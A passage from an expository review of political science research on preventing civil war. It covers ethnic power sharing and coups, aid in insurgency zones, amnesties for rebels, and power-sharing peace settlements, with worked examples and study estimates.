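| Both strong | 45% | 45% | 0.40 | 0.40 | They share power |
| Weak rival | 45% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.40 | A excludes B |
| Weak ruling group | 20% | 45% | 0.40 | 0.65 | A excludes B |
| Both weak | 20% | 20% | 0.65 | 0.65 | Whoever moves first excludes the other |

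When the rival group, B, is weak, the ruling group, A, throws it out of government because A expects to win the war that follows. When A is weak, it would rather share power than fight, but it expects B to stage a coup and leave it with only 0.05. A therefore excludes B for protection, even though B is strong enough to fight a serious war. Syria's Alawites seem to fit this case. The last row shows that equal strength isn't enough for power sharing, since two groups that are both too weak to regain power once excluded each have a strong reason to strike first.

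The example assumes that a surprise seizure always succeeds. If coups often fail, B has less reason to attempt one, and a weak ruling group can share power more safely.

The key factor in this theory is whether a group can reach the capital, which is different from whether it can fight. *Disaggregating Ethno-Nationalist Civil Wars* (Buhaug, Cederman and Rød 2008) found that conflict was more likely when an excluded group was powerful, lived far from the capital, or lived in rough terrain. A remote group in the mountains may therefore be able to sustain a rebellion for years without threatening the president. On Roessler and Ohls's account, the president has little reason to share power with such a group, which could lead to a long war at the edge of the country.

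Roessler's analysis of 35 African countries mostly fits the theory. Where both the government and its challengers were strong, there was more power sharing and less rebellion, but *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* also reports a higher risk of coups. A self-enforcing arrangement is thus one that both sides have reason to keep, though their leaders may still fear each other.

South Sudan is harder to explain. Machar's forces had fought the main southern movement for about a decade after 1991, so Kiir had good reason to expect a war if he tried to eliminate him, but he tried anyway. He may have doubted that the Nuer could take the capital, or feared an immediate coup more than a later war. Either explanation is consistent with the theory, which makes it difficult to test against a single case.

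Sharing power can also make a ruler easier to overthrow. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that a deal shares power only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. Saudi citizens with well-paid public jobs, for instance, get a share of the spoils but cannot stop the state from taking it back. Where institutions are weak, a group may need armed force to protect its share, and it can use the same force to overthrow the ruler.

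This can make a ruler prefer war. The group in the earlier example has a 40% chance of winning, and fighting would take 0.15 from the group's expected share and 0.2 from the government's. The government can therefore expect 0.40 if it fights now. If giving the group a part in the army would raise its chance of winning to 80%, the group would then accept nothing less than 0.65. That would leave the government with 0.35, so it fights while it is still the stronger side. Both sides would be better off with a deal if the group could promise not to use its new strength. Paine calls this a commitment problem for the opposition, the reverse of the usual worry about whether governments keep their promises.

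A ruling party that decides who gets office could help, because it limits both the ruler and his rivals. South Sudan's governing party was due to choose its chairman and presidential nominee at a convention in 2013. Roessler thinks the convention could have settled the contest peacefully, but Kiir feared he would lose, so he tried to prevent a secret ballot and then postponed the convention indefinitely.

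### Does inclusion harden ethnic divisions?

Wucherpfennig summarises an objection from some scholars that giving out power by ethnic group makes ethnicity more important. Leaders who hold office as a group's representatives have a reason to keep it united and distinct, and their rivals within the group can win support by making more extreme demands. An article on allAfrica describes something similar in South Sudan, where groups increasingly treat government positions as possessions to guard against rival communities. But it also blames Kiir for setting communities against one another, so inclusion may not have caused the hostility.

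Fixed shares can cause trouble when populations change. Lebanon guaranteed its presidency to the Maronite Christians, and Shiite leaders grew resentful as their community's share of the population rose. Shiites joined the civil war that began in 1975 even though they were already in government. Bormann and colleagues note that some countries don't name particular groups and have only general rules, such as a requirement to include minority parties in government. These rules seem less likely to become outdated, but they give any one group less certainty of a place in government.

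Including a group's leaders may not satisfy its radicals either. Of the 27 conflicts started by included groups, ten were secessionist, and these typically involved splinter factions, such as the United Liberation Front of Assam in India, that rejected the deal their group's leaders had accepted. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict* presents a model in which the main source of violence is uncertainty about how large such factions are. It argues that rulers form larger coalitions when they are less sure of the threats they face, whereas they would be expected to form smaller ones if fear of coups always led to exclusion.

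The main reply to the sceptics is that included groups rebel less often on average, even though governments tend to include dangerous groups. Many of the sceptics' examples are countries where power sharing collapsed. Several of the studies with contrary findings measure formal rules, which governments may not follow, while the Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) dataset measures who actually holds power.

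This reply is fairly convincing about the choice between including and excluding a group that already matters politically, but it offers less evidence on whether a country would be safer if politics were not organised around ethnicity. EPR compares politically relevant groups with one another and leaves out people whose ethnicity never became a political issue. If inclusion led more groups to organise along ethnic lines, they would appear in the data as new groups, and most would be at peace in any given year. The group-level rates could then look reassuring while the country became more divided.

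## Aid and public services in areas of insurgency

Bringing a group's leaders into government may do little for villagers who live among rebel fighters. A government can also accommodate those villagers directly by providing clinics, wells, jobs or cash. Most studies of such aid count attacks in places where an insurgency has already begun, so they offer more evidence about weakening a rebellion than about preventing one.

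### Why aid might reduce violence, or increase it

An army fighting insurgents is usually better armed than they are but often can't tell who they are, while villagers often can. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, model insurgency as a contest for this information. In their model, a village informs on the rebels if g + v > n, where g is the value of the services it would get under government control, v is the harm it suffers from rebel violence, and n is its sympathy for the rebels.

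Suppose the government knows only that n is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If g and v are both 2, there is a 40% chance that the village informs. If soldiers can act successfully on half of all tips, the government has a 20% chance of controlling the area. Raising g to 4 increases that chance to 30%. But if soldiers can act successfully on only a tenth of tips, the same increase in services raises the chance of control from 4% to 6%, so in this theory services and soldiers each make the other more useful.

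The services must also depend on government control. If the village would keep its clinic under the rebels, the clinic gives villagers no reason to inform, and the chance that the village informs stays at 20% however good the clinic is. Some officials attach this condition. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects in Afghanistan, 61% would have halted a project if local people had become more supportive of insurgents.

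A simpler theory is that people with jobs have more to lose by joining a rebellion, which economists call a higher opportunity cost. If that is right, even paying people for useless work should reduce violence, whereas under the information theory aid should reduce violence only if it provides a service that people value.

People may also fight over aid. In 2006 an American battalion in Baghdad paid for rubbish collection, and the trucks soon came under attack. The battalion commander learned that the owner of a competing rubbish firm had sent the attackers.

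Rebels may also sabotage an aid project because they expect it to turn villagers towards the government. This gives them a reason to attack before the project starts, much as a declining state may start a preventive war. Aid that would have won people over could therefore increase violence.

### Small projects in Iraq

American commanders in Iraq could fund local projects through the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP). Berman and colleagues compared about $3.1 billion of spending, nearly all of it from CERP, with 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces. The data cover 104 districts from 2004 to 2008.

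Districts that received more money had more attacks, because commanders spent more where they expected violence. To reduce this selection bias, the study compared each district's change in spending with its change in attacks over the same half-year, allowing for the district's earlier trend. The table shows the estimated change in attacks for each extra dollar spent per resident.

| Spending | Period | Change in attacks per 100,000 people per half-year | 95% confidence interval |
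|---|---|---|---|
| All CERP projects | 2004–2006 | +0.4 | −0.1 to +0.9 |
| All CERP projects | 2007–2008 | −1.6 | −2.7 to −0.5 |
| CERP projects up to $50,000 | 2004–2008 | −5.4 | −8.4 to −2.3 |
| CERP projects over $50,000 | 2004–2008 | −0.8 | −1.6 to −0.1 |
| Other reconstruction | 2004–2008 | +0.07 | −0.005 to +0.15 |

From 2007, the army spent roughly $63,000 for each attack avoided. Over the whole period, it spent about $19,000 per attack avoided on projects of up to $50,000. But commanders spent only about $1.24 per resident on these small projects in an average half-year. At the estimated rate, that would prevent about 7 attacks per 100,000 people, while the average number of attacks was 59 per 100,000.

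Small projects may have worked better because officers in the area could approve them, and those officers knew what local people wanted. Larger projects needed approval from more distant superiors. The other reconstruction programmes, which made up about 90% of spending, did not detectably reduce violence.

CERP became more effective in 2007, when the United States sent more troops and moved many of them from large bases into neighbourhoods, where they patrolled on foot. Most of the extra troops went to the Baghdad area, but the results were much the same when Baghdad's nine districts were excluded from the analysis. Berman and colleagues therefore credit the new tactics more than the number of troops.

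Commanders did not assign the projects at random, however, and may have started some of them in districts that were already becoming safe enough to work in. That would make the spending look more effective than it was. Berman and colleagues think any remaining bias makes it look less effective, because commanders sent money where they expected trouble. Violence in Sunni areas also began to fall in late 2006, before the change in tactics and after local leaders in Anbar province had turned against foreign militants, so aid can explain only part of the decline.

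The study did not measure how often people informed on rebels, so its evidence for the information theory is indirect. It does give some evidence against the jobs theory. Iraqi districts with higher unemployment had, if anything, fewer attacks, and other research found the same in Afghanistan and the Philippines. But in Colombia, Dube and Vargas found that higher prices for agricultural exports reduced insurgent violence, as the jobs theory predicts. Jobs may matter more where rebels need many local recruits than where a few people can plant a bomb.

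### Two programmes in the Philippines

Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied two Philippine aid programmes run by the same government department and found that one increased violence and the other reduced it.

*Aid Under Fire* (2012) examined KALAHI-CIDSS, a programme that let villagers propose small infrastructure projects and elect representatives to choose among them. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province were eligible, so the study could compare municipalities just above and below the cutoff. *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (2014) examined Pantawid Pamilya, which paid poor families who sent their children to school and had them vaccinated. The World Bank had randomly chosen which villages would receive the money first.

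| | Community projects | Cash transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Places compared | 399 municipalities near the cutoff | 130 villages, half of them receiving transfers |
| Size of benefit | About $6,000 per village in each round | About $200 to $370 per family a year |
| Delivery | Public meetings, then construction | Mostly electronic bank transfers |
| Estimated effect | 0.07 to 0.11 more casualties per municipality per month | 0.10 to 0.12 fewer incidents per village per year |
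| When the effect was largest | Six months before the scheduled start | First year |

Community projects roughly doubled casualties in municipalities near the cutoff, where the average was 0.078 a month. About half or more of the extra casualties came in the six months when officials were explaining the programme, before any money arrived. Insurgents started most of the additional violence, and government forces suffered most of the losses. Casualties involving criminal gangs did not rise.

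This pattern fits sabotage better than looting, since thieves would have waited for the money. But rebels might also have attacked early to extort money from officials in return for letting the projects go ahead. Crost and colleagues left both possibilities open in 2012, while the abstract of the 2014 published version mentions only sabotage. Rebels had some success in blocking the programme, as several municipalities declined to take part or lost their place over security concerns.

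The result may also depend on the data. Arcand, Bah and Labonne used newspaper reports and found that the same programme reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. Crost and colleagues used military records, which contain many more incidents. Soldiers could misreport who started a fight more easily than the number of their own dead and wounded.

The cash transfers involved no meetings or buildings that rebels could attack. The military also assessed insurgent influence as lower in villages that received the transfers, and the violence did not seem to move to neighbouring villages. The condition attached to the money may also have helped. An official said that wives in Basilan province pressed their husbands to hand in their guns because they feared the family would be taken for rebels and lose its payments.

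The experiment was small for studying events as rare as attacks. Across the 65 villages that received transfers, the estimates amount to only about 13 to 16 fewer incidents over two years. The effect also seems to have faded, as the published version of the study reports a fall in violence only in the first nine months. Perhaps people were grateful at first and then came to take the payments for granted.

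Premand and Rohner (2024), in *Cash and Conflict*, studied a much larger experiment in Niger, a government cash programme that covered nearly 4,000 villages over seven years. The cash did not reduce violence, and it briefly raised the probability of a conflict event by 0.63 percentage points. Many of the attacks were carried out by foreign rebel groups such as Boko Haram, which depend less on local goodwill and may have wanted to discredit the government. Cash may be harder to sabotage than a building project, but rebels can still attack the people who receive it.

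### Whether the government already controls the area

In *Modest, Secure, and Informed* (2013), Berman, Felter and colleagues studied Iraq again, using data on where American battalions were stationed. In districts with no battalion, small CERP projects had no detectable effect on attacks. With each battalion present, every dollar spent per resident reduced attacks by about 1.2 more per 100,000 people. Small projects were also almost three times as effective in districts with a team of development experts.

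This supports the idea that services and soldiers work best together, as Dell and Querubin's comparison of Marine and Army regions in Vietnam also suggested. But the evidence was weaker when Berman and colleagues measured troops per resident instead of per district, with the interaction between services and troops statistically significant for only one of the three programmes they tested.

Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme gave villages grants for projects chosen by elected councils. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied it with a randomised experiment in 500 villages. In 2011 they reported that it increased support for the government, but found no evidence that it reduced attacks. Attacks were too rare to measure the effect well. Before the programme, the average village had 0.02 incidents within a kilometre over four years, or about ten across the whole sample.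 In a 2012 version, they found that attitudes and security improved overall, but not in the districts that were most violent at the start.

India's rural employment guarantee, which promised households up to 100 days of paid work a year, had mixed effects on the country's Maoist insurgency. Khanna and Zimmermann found that violence rose at first, largely because the police launched more attacks, whereas in the Philippines the insurgents did. More police attacks are what one would expect if villagers had begun to inform, so a rise in violence doesn't always mean that aid has failed to win people over. Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur found that the programme reduced violence over a longer period, mainly in states that were able to run it well. Fetzer found that it weakened the link between poor monsoons and conflict, which supports the jobs theory, because the programme offered work when harvests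 failed.

Christoph Zürcher's 2017 systematic review of 19 studies concluded that aid in conflict zones is more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and that it seems to reduce violence only in fairly secure areas. Later evidence from Niger fits his conclusion. But a count of studies that combines food shipments, roads and cash is weak evidence about any particular programme. Some individual findings are also disputed. Nunn and Qian found that American food aid increased conflict, for example, but Christian and Barrett have argued that the method led Nunn and Qian to mistake coinciding trends for an effect.

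A government that wants aid to reduce violence should probably begin where its forces can already protect people, keep projects small, and avoid announcing them long before it can deliver. It should also choose benefits that rebels can't easily seize or block. Aid is therefore least useful where the insurgency is strongest. Withholding services from areas under rebel control may give residents more reason to inform on the rebels, but it also punishes people who may have no safe way to do so.

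### When aid stops

In January 2025 the United States suspended the programmes of its Agency for International Development (USAID). The agency's payments to African countries fell by about 90% in February, then partly recovered. The decision came from American politics rather than events in Africa, so it is a better test of aid's effect on conflict than most cuts, which donors may make because a country is becoming more dangerous.

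Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026), in *Aid, Interrupted*, compared 44 African countries according to whether they had received more or less than the median aid per person. In the more dependent countries, battles between armed groups rose by about 12% in the first months after aid was interrupted. Militia violence against civilians rose by 10% to 14% several months later. The increases came mainly in countries with weak or corrupt governments.

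Tan and colleagues detected no change in conflict as a whole. They also estimated effects on nine outcomes in each month of 2025, over 100 estimates in total, so about five would appear statistically significant by chance. The increase in battles is plausible but not firmly established.

*Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compares 870 regions within African countries. Conflict rose by 12.3% in the regions that had relied most on USAID, according to Harris Public Policy, the school where one of the researchers works. Grist reported a 7.3% rise in battles. The increase in conflict was smaller where local institutions were inclusive.

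Both studies found that the cuts did more damage where institutions were weak, but they differ on the order of events. LMU's *Canceling development aid can exacerbate conflicts* (2026) reports that, in the regional data, protests and riots intensified immediately and larger conflicts grew over months. Tan and colleagues found an immediate rise in battles and no clear change in protests.

Violence can rise both when aid arrives and when it ends, because ending aid doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting it. People who lose their jobs may become easier to recruit, and a government that loses money may no longer be able to pay its soldiers or keep its bargains with armed groups. Those groups then have less reason to refrain from violence, because they expect fewer future payments. Roads and supplies that aid paid for may still be worth fighting over.

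According to Newsday, Rohner and colleagues cautioned that their findings show the effect of a sudden disruption, not that more aid would reduce conflict. Phasing aid out might give governments time to replace lost jobs and services, but neither study compared a gradual withdrawal with an abrupt one.

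## Amnesty for rebels

Aid may win over the villagers who live among rebels, but the rebels have another reason to keep fighting. Armed rebellion is a serious crime, so they may go to prison if they go home.

An amnesty is a law or policy that removes criminal liability for a category of offences. It halts prosecutions or prevents them from starting, whereas a pardon forgives someone already convicted. A surrender scheme encourages fighters to give themselves up individually, and may or may not protect them from prosecution. Demobilisation payments give former fighters money or training but don't change their legal position. Governments often combine these measures, and many amnesties also free convicts or shorten their sentences. Turkey's 2026 law on the PKK only defers prosecution, which makes it closer to probation than to amnesty.

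### Timing, conditions and grave crimes

PeaceRep's *Amnesties* describes a database of 318 amnesties that 94 countries granted in connection with armed conflict between 1990 and 2023.

| When the government granted it | Share | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| During fighting, without talks | 44% | To weaken the rebels by getting fighters to surrender |
| Before talks | 6% | To make it safe for rebels to negotiate |
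| During talks | 14% | To build confidence |
| As a result of a comprehensive peace agreement | 23% | To carry out the settlement |
| After such an agreement | 12% | Often to protect people from trials that the agreement allowed |

These categories don't separate amnesties that follow a military victory from other amnesties. *Amnesties and Inclusive Political Settlements* (Mallinder 2018) reviews research by Lie, Binningsbø and Gates, who found that most victors did not offer amnesty. Those who do may want the former opposition's political and economic support.

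Of the 318 amnesties, 52% were unconditional. Most of the others required people to surrender, disarm or give up violence. Only 13% required them to do something for victims, such as telling the truth or paying reparations. South Africa, for instance, gave amnesty to people who confessed their political crimes to its Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

Some amnesties cover only rebellion and similar offences, while others extend to massacres and torture. Nicaragua's 1990 law covered all offences, but Guatemala's 1996 law excluded genocide, torture and forced disappearance. International law favours the Guatemalan approach. According to the ICRC's *Amnesties and IHL purpose and scope*, a treaty on civil wars calls for the broadest possible amnesty once hostilities end, but customary law excludes war crimes. Many governments ignore this exclusion. Of the 318 amnesties, 41% covered grave crimes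 and 26% explicitly excluded at least some of them.

These percentages depend heavily on how coders read vague laws. In an earlier version of the database, with 289 amnesties up to 2016, Mallinder reported that 22% covered grave crimes and 37% were unconditional. The 29 additional amnesties are too few to explain the increases, so the coders must have reclassified or replaced many of the older cases.

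### Why an amnesty might work, and why it might backfire

Suppose a rebel commander would serve 20 years in prison if convicted. If he fights on, he has a 40% chance of going to prison, or 8 expected years. If he surrenders without an amnesty, the chance is 80%, or 16 expected years. If he surrenders under an amnesty that he thinks has a 25% chance of failing to keep him out of prison, he can expect 5 years. He will therefore fight on without an amnesty, but surrender if offered one that he thinks has less than a 40% chance of failing.

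Rebels seem to care about amnesty. In the Central African Republic, armed groups repeatedly refused to negotiate or disarm without a general amnesty, according to the Egmont Institute's *Justice Peace and Amnesties in CAR* (2019). A national forum there had rejected amnesty in 2015.

One objection to amnesty is that people who expect forgiveness have less to fear from starting a revolt. Another is that victims who see killers go free may take revenge themselves. Rebels may also fight harder if they see an offer as a trick or a sign that the government is losing. In *Stick Then Carrot* (2021), Daniels argues that governments should offer amnesty when they are winning. Rebels would then presumably be less likely to mistake the offer for a sign of desperation.

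### Amnesties while the fighting continues

*Deals with the Devil?* (Dancy 2018) studies amnesties in internal wars since 1946. Of 297 amnesty laws, 60% came during the fighting, according to Dancy's *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*. These wartime amnesties did not make wars more likely to end and were associated with longer wars.

In one version of Dancy's analysis, covering 2,194 conflict-years, the odds that a conflict would end were about a third as high when the government granted an amnesty during the fighting (odds ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.50). Governments were more likely to grant amnesties in intense wars and where they had already tried them, so this result doesn't show that amnesties prolong wars. Dancy's main analysis matched cases on these and other conditions, but not on information that only the government had.

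Amnesties aimed at individual fighters also have a poor record. Reiter, another researcher Mallinder reviews, found that only four of 28 amnesties meant to encourage surrender led large numbers of rebels to give up. He acknowledged that small surrenders often go unreported.

Daniels reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2016 thesis, which counted only amnesties that protected rebel leaders. According to Mallinder, Daniels found that generous amnesties reduced fighting, and that those granted during negotiations had a larger effect and could help end a conflict. They could also lead other rebel groups to surrender later, or free the government to concentrate its forces on groups still fighting.

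Daniels and Dancy disagree partly because they measured different things. Daniels looked at both whether a conflict ended and whether annual deaths fell below 1,000. If a few hundred fighters accept an amnesty and deaths fall from 1,100 to 900, the amnesty succeeds by the second measure, but not by Dancy's, which requires the conflict to end. The death threshold seems fairer for an offer meant only to weaken the rebels, but a government that expects such an offer to end the war will probably be disappointed.

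### Amnesties after the fighting stops

Dancy found that amnesties did help keep the peace once fighting had ended. The table gives hazard ratios for a return to conflict, relative to no amnesty, based on 389 cases in which a conflict had stopped. Fighting later resumed in 148 of them. These models did not use matching, but matched models gave similar results.

| Amnesty after the fighting stopped | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
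|---|---|---|
| Any amnesty | 0.54 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
| Within a peace agreement | 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.72 |
| Outside a peace agreement | 0.62 | 0.34 to 1.13 |
| Without immunity for grave crimes | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.81 |
| With immunity for grave crimes | 0.53 | 0.26 to 1.05 |

Dancy concludes that amnesties for grave crimes have no observable pacifying effect. But the estimates in the last two rows are nearly the same, although only one is statistically significant, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two kinds of amnesty. There are strong moral and legal reasons not to forgive grave crimes, but these figures don't show that forgiving them makes peace less likely to last. The advantage of putting an amnesty in a peace agreement looks larger, though a direct test did not find it significant either.

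Selection bias could also explain part of the overall effect. Enemies who can agree on an amnesty may already trust each other more than those who can't, which would make them less likely to fight again.

Other studies disagree about when amnesty helps. Mallinder describes a 2009 paper in which Melander found that peace agreements with amnesty provisions were less likely to fail within two years, but only under authoritarian governments. Lie and colleagues found in 2007 that amnesty was associated with shorter periods of peace, though they called their results preliminary.

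Cho studied amnesty combined with power sharing. *Conditions for enduring peace* (Cho 2024) analysed 64 power-sharing agreements that ended civil wars between 1989 and 2006, and concluded that such agreements make another war less likely by easing the former enemies' fears for their security. Cho's 2023 dissertation, *Lasting peace*, used 78 agreements from the same years and found strong support for the claim that peace lasts longer when the agreement includes an amnesty. Cho argues that an amnesty lowers the risk of punishment and is also a costly signal of good faith, which eases the commitment problem.

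But 64 agreements is a small sample. If half of them included an amnesty, and 8 of those 32 failed compared with 12 of the other 32, the failure rate would be a third lower with an amnesty. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, however, would run from 35 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. The 78 agreements in the dissertation come from the same period, so they are not an independent test.

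All of these studies measure peace by the absence of armed conflict, so they can miss other violence. Alvarez points out in *Pacifying Elites Endangering Communities* that in some countries, homicide rose so much after the war that it killed more people than the war had.

### Prosecutors who are not bound by the promise

Rebels may doubt even a government's sincere promise of immunity, because foreign and international courts may prosecute them anyway. The International Criminal Court (ICC), founded in 2002, tries people for atrocities when national courts fail to act. Its prosecutors don't recognise national amnesties for such crimes, especially for leaders. If the chance that the commander's amnesty fails rises from 25% to 50%, his expected prison time after surrendering rises to 10 years, and he does better to keep fighting.

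In 2006 Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni offered amnesty to the leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, although the International Criminal Court had already issued warrants for their arrest. A court spokesperson replied that Uganda was obliged to help arrest them. Joseph Kony, the group's leader, did not attend the signing of a peace agreement in April 2008 because he feared arrest, according to Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025).

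In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, Prorok (2017) tested the effect of ICC involvement on all civil conflicts from 2002 to 2013. Involvement made a conflict significantly less likely to end when leaders faced little risk of punishment at home. The effect was weaker where that risk was high, since a leader who expects torture or execution at home fears that more than a trial in The Hague. Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander whose life was in danger from infighting, asked to be handed over to the court in 2013.

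So the ICC prolongs wars most where a government could otherwise offer rebel leaders real safety. But Just Security also cites evidence that the court deters atrocities, so keeping it out of a conflict could lead to more civilian deaths.

The risk of prosecution abroad can also make an amnesty at home more attractive. About 55% of rebel groups have a presence in another country, and leaders who might face arrest there have more reason to go home. In *Crumbling Safe Havens?* (2026), Kim found that groups exposed to this risk were more likely to obtain an amnesty. In *The Double Bind of International Justice* (2026), Kim adds that wars are more likely to end when the risk of prosecution is high abroad but low at home, though rebels then attack more civilians to strengthen their bargaining position. When the risk is high in both places, wars last longer but rebels attack fewer civilians.

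### Colombia's partial amnesty

Colombia tried to shield most fighters from prosecution without granting amnesty for the worst crimes. In November 2016 the government signed a peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, and an amnesty law followed within five weeks. People responsible for crimes against humanity, massacres or rape had to go before a special tribunal. They could avoid prison if they told the whole truth, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Amnesty A Blessing in Disguise* (2020).

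The tribunal issued its first sentences in September 2025, almost nine years after the peace agreement. It convicted seven former FARC leaders over more than 21,000 kidnappings, and its sentences emphasised reparation over imprisonment, according to International IDEA's *Special Jurisdiction for Peace delivers its first two rulings* (2025). The leaders had made peace without knowing what their punishment would be, which suggests that rebels don't always need complete immunity, although the agreement also offered them much else.

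Ten years after Colombia's peace agreement, the outcome is mixed. MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026) reports that more than 500 former fighters have been killed and that the present government considers the agreement a mistake. The Kroc Institute, which monitors the agreement, estimates the 36% figure. The UN's top official in the country warned in October 2026 that growing insecurity was straining the deal, according to Global Issues' *Colombia peace deal must endure as insecurity grows, Security Council hears* (2026).

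A promise of amnesty is easier to keep than most promises, because it mainly requires passing a law. Governments carried out 83% of the amnesty commitments in the peace agreements that Mallinder examined. But an amnesty protects former rebels from prosecution, not from murder, and a fighter deciding whether to disarm has to consider both dangers.

### Whether amnesty prevents new rebellions

An amnesty that helps to end one war could make the next one more likely. In Wucherpfennig's game, a weak group stays quiet if fighting is worth −0.05 to it. Suppose that value includes a deduction of 0.08 for fear of prison. If the group is certain of an amnesty, fighting is worth 0.03, and it revolts. A stronger group that would have fought without the amnesty also fights with it.

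Dancy argues that amnesties for atrocities show future rebels that extreme violence goes unpunished. Colombia could fit this argument, since it passed amnesty laws or similar measures for armed groups in 1997, 2002, 2005 and 2016, according to JusticeInfo's *Making good use of amnesties in peace processes*. In Dancy's data, each earlier amnesty was associated with a roughly 30% higher rate of return to conflict. But a country that keeps having wars will also keep granting amnesties, so the association doesn't show that amnesties encouraged anyone to revolt.

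An amnesty that makes other groups even slightly more likely to rebel could cause as much conflict as it prevents. Suppose an amnesty lowers one group's chance of fighting again within ten years from 40% to 24%, which prevents 0.16 wars on average. If the country has ten other groups, and seeing the amnesty raises each one's yearly risk of revolt from 1% to 1.2%, it causes about 0.18 extra revolts over the same period and cancels the benefit. Dancy, Daniels and Cho all studied countries that had already had a war, and none of them measured whether an amnesty for one group led a previously peaceful group to rebel.

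## Power-sharing settlements after civil war

An amnesty can keep former rebels out of prison, but it gives them no say in the state they fought, which may turn on them once they disarm. Many peace agreements therefore also guarantee them a share of power. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, partly because they define power sharing differently.

### Two ways of classifying power sharing

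Power-sharing settlements can be classified by what the former enemies share. Political power sharing gives them a joint role in government, for example through a coalition cabinet, proportional representation in parliament or a minority veto. Territorial power sharing gives regions their own powers. Military power sharing gives each side posts in the army, the police or the security ministries. Economic power sharing gives the former enemies joint control of economic institutions, or gives regions a say over public money.

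*Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, by Strøm, Gates and colleagues, instead classifies institutions by how they share power. Inclusive institutions make groups decide together, as in Lebanon, which reserves particular offices for particular religious communities. Dispersive institutions let groups decide separately, as in a federation. Constraining institutions limit what officeholders can do to other people, as independent courts do.

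One agreement can contain all three. The Dayton Agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, is an example.

| Provision | What the parties shared | How they shared it |
|---|---|---|
| A presidency of one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb | Political power | Inclusive |
| Two largely self-governing entities | Territorial power | Dispersive |
| A separate army for each entity | Military power | Dispersive |
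| A central bank with board members from both entities | Economic power | Inclusive |
| A constitutional court and directly enforceable human rights | None of the four | Constraining |

The last row doesn't fit the first classification, because a court that protects everyone's liberties doesn't give any particular group a share. According to Mueller and Rauh, diplomats use the term even more narrowly, mostly to mean a joint executive such as a government of national unity, so only the first row would clearly count.

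### Whether more power sharing brings longer peace

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, using survival analysis to estimate how long peace lasted. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement combined more of the four forms of power-sharing (political, territorial, military and economic). This may be because each form protects a group if another fails. A group that loses every vote in the cabinet may still feel safe if it runs its own region and has officers in the army.

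But 38 settlements is a small sample for this comparison. Each settlement can include zero to four forms of power sharing, so there are fewer than eight settlements, on average, for each number. Enemies who agreed on four forms may also have been readier for peace than those who agreed on only one.

Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) reached an apparently contrary result in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*. Using worldwide data on the onset and recurrence of civil war, they found that only constraining institutions made war less likely. They argue that a cabinet post protects a group's leaders, while civil liberties and independent judges protect ordinary people, who then have less reason to join a rebellion and are harder for the government to repress.

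Both findings can be true because the studies covered different sets of countries. Hartzell and Hoddie looked only at countries that had just negotiated an end to a civil war, whereas Gates and colleagues looked at countries in general. Bormann and colleagues, a team that includes Gates, report that in the worldwide data, inclusive institutions helped only in societies that had recently been through a civil conflict.

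Suppose inclusive institutions cut the yearly risk of war from 10% to 5% in 20 countries that have recently fought, and make no difference in 160 others. Someone who studied only the 20 would see the risk halve. Across all 180 countries, the average fall would be less than 0.6 percentage points, which a worldwide study could easily fail to detect.

The two teams also counted different institutions. Hartzell and Hoddie's four forms of power sharing don't include courts or civil liberties, so their result can't show whether constraining institutions work. Their sample probably contained few such institutions anyway, since Strøm and colleagues found them comparatively rare in countries with current or recent civil conflicts.

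Dividing offices may also lead to another kind of power sharing, independent courts, which could later help to keep the peace. In *Power Sharing and the Rule of Law* (2019), Hartzell and Hoddie examined countries that had civil wars between 1948 and 2006, and found that power sharing was associated with a stronger rule of law. They argue that it encourages judicial independence and makes judges and politicians feel secure enough to commit themselves to the law.

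The evidence for constraining institutions has its own selection problem. Strøm and colleagues found that these institutions are closely correlated with electoral democracy, and countries with free elections and independent judges differ from other countries in many ways. Peace may also make it easier for judges to be independent. A government emerging from civil war may be unable to offer a trustworthy court. It can fill a cabinet post quickly, but people learn whether a court is independent only when the judges rule against the government and the government obeys.

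### How much violence falls after an agreement

Mueller and Rauh built monthly forecasts of violence from each country's history of fighting and the topics covered in about five million news articles. They then compared the months before and after each agreement with matched periods that had the same distribution of forecast risk but no agreement.

Of the roughly 440 agreements in their data, 73 were comprehensive, meaning the parties tried to resolve the whole conflict by agreeing on substantive issues. The table gives the estimates Mueller and Rauh published in 2024.

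| Agreements | Occurrence of violence | Intensity of violence |
|---|---|---|
| All power-sharing agreements | 8% lower | 18% lower |
| Comprehensive agreements | 10% lower | 30% lower |

In a country that would have violence in ten months of the year and 1,000 deaths without an agreement, either an average or a comprehensive agreement would reduce the violence to about nine months. If intensity means deaths, the average agreement would reduce deaths to 820 and the comprehensive one to 700. Either would save many lives, but people in that country would still say they were at war.

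The published estimates for comprehensive agreements are considerably smaller than the 20 percentage points and 60% in the 2023 draft. The draft figures may be higher partly because they describe the situation after twelve months, and Mueller and Rauh find that the effect of comprehensive agreements seems to grow over time. Even so, the revision shows how much such estimates can depend on the details of the analysis, and the published estimates are the better guide.

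One worry is that enemies sign agreements when the fighting is already dying down. In the draft, Mueller and Rauh found no clear trend in violence before agreements, and their news-based forecasts did not predict the drop that followed. But news reports can omit what the parties knew privately, such as their soldiers' exhaustion.

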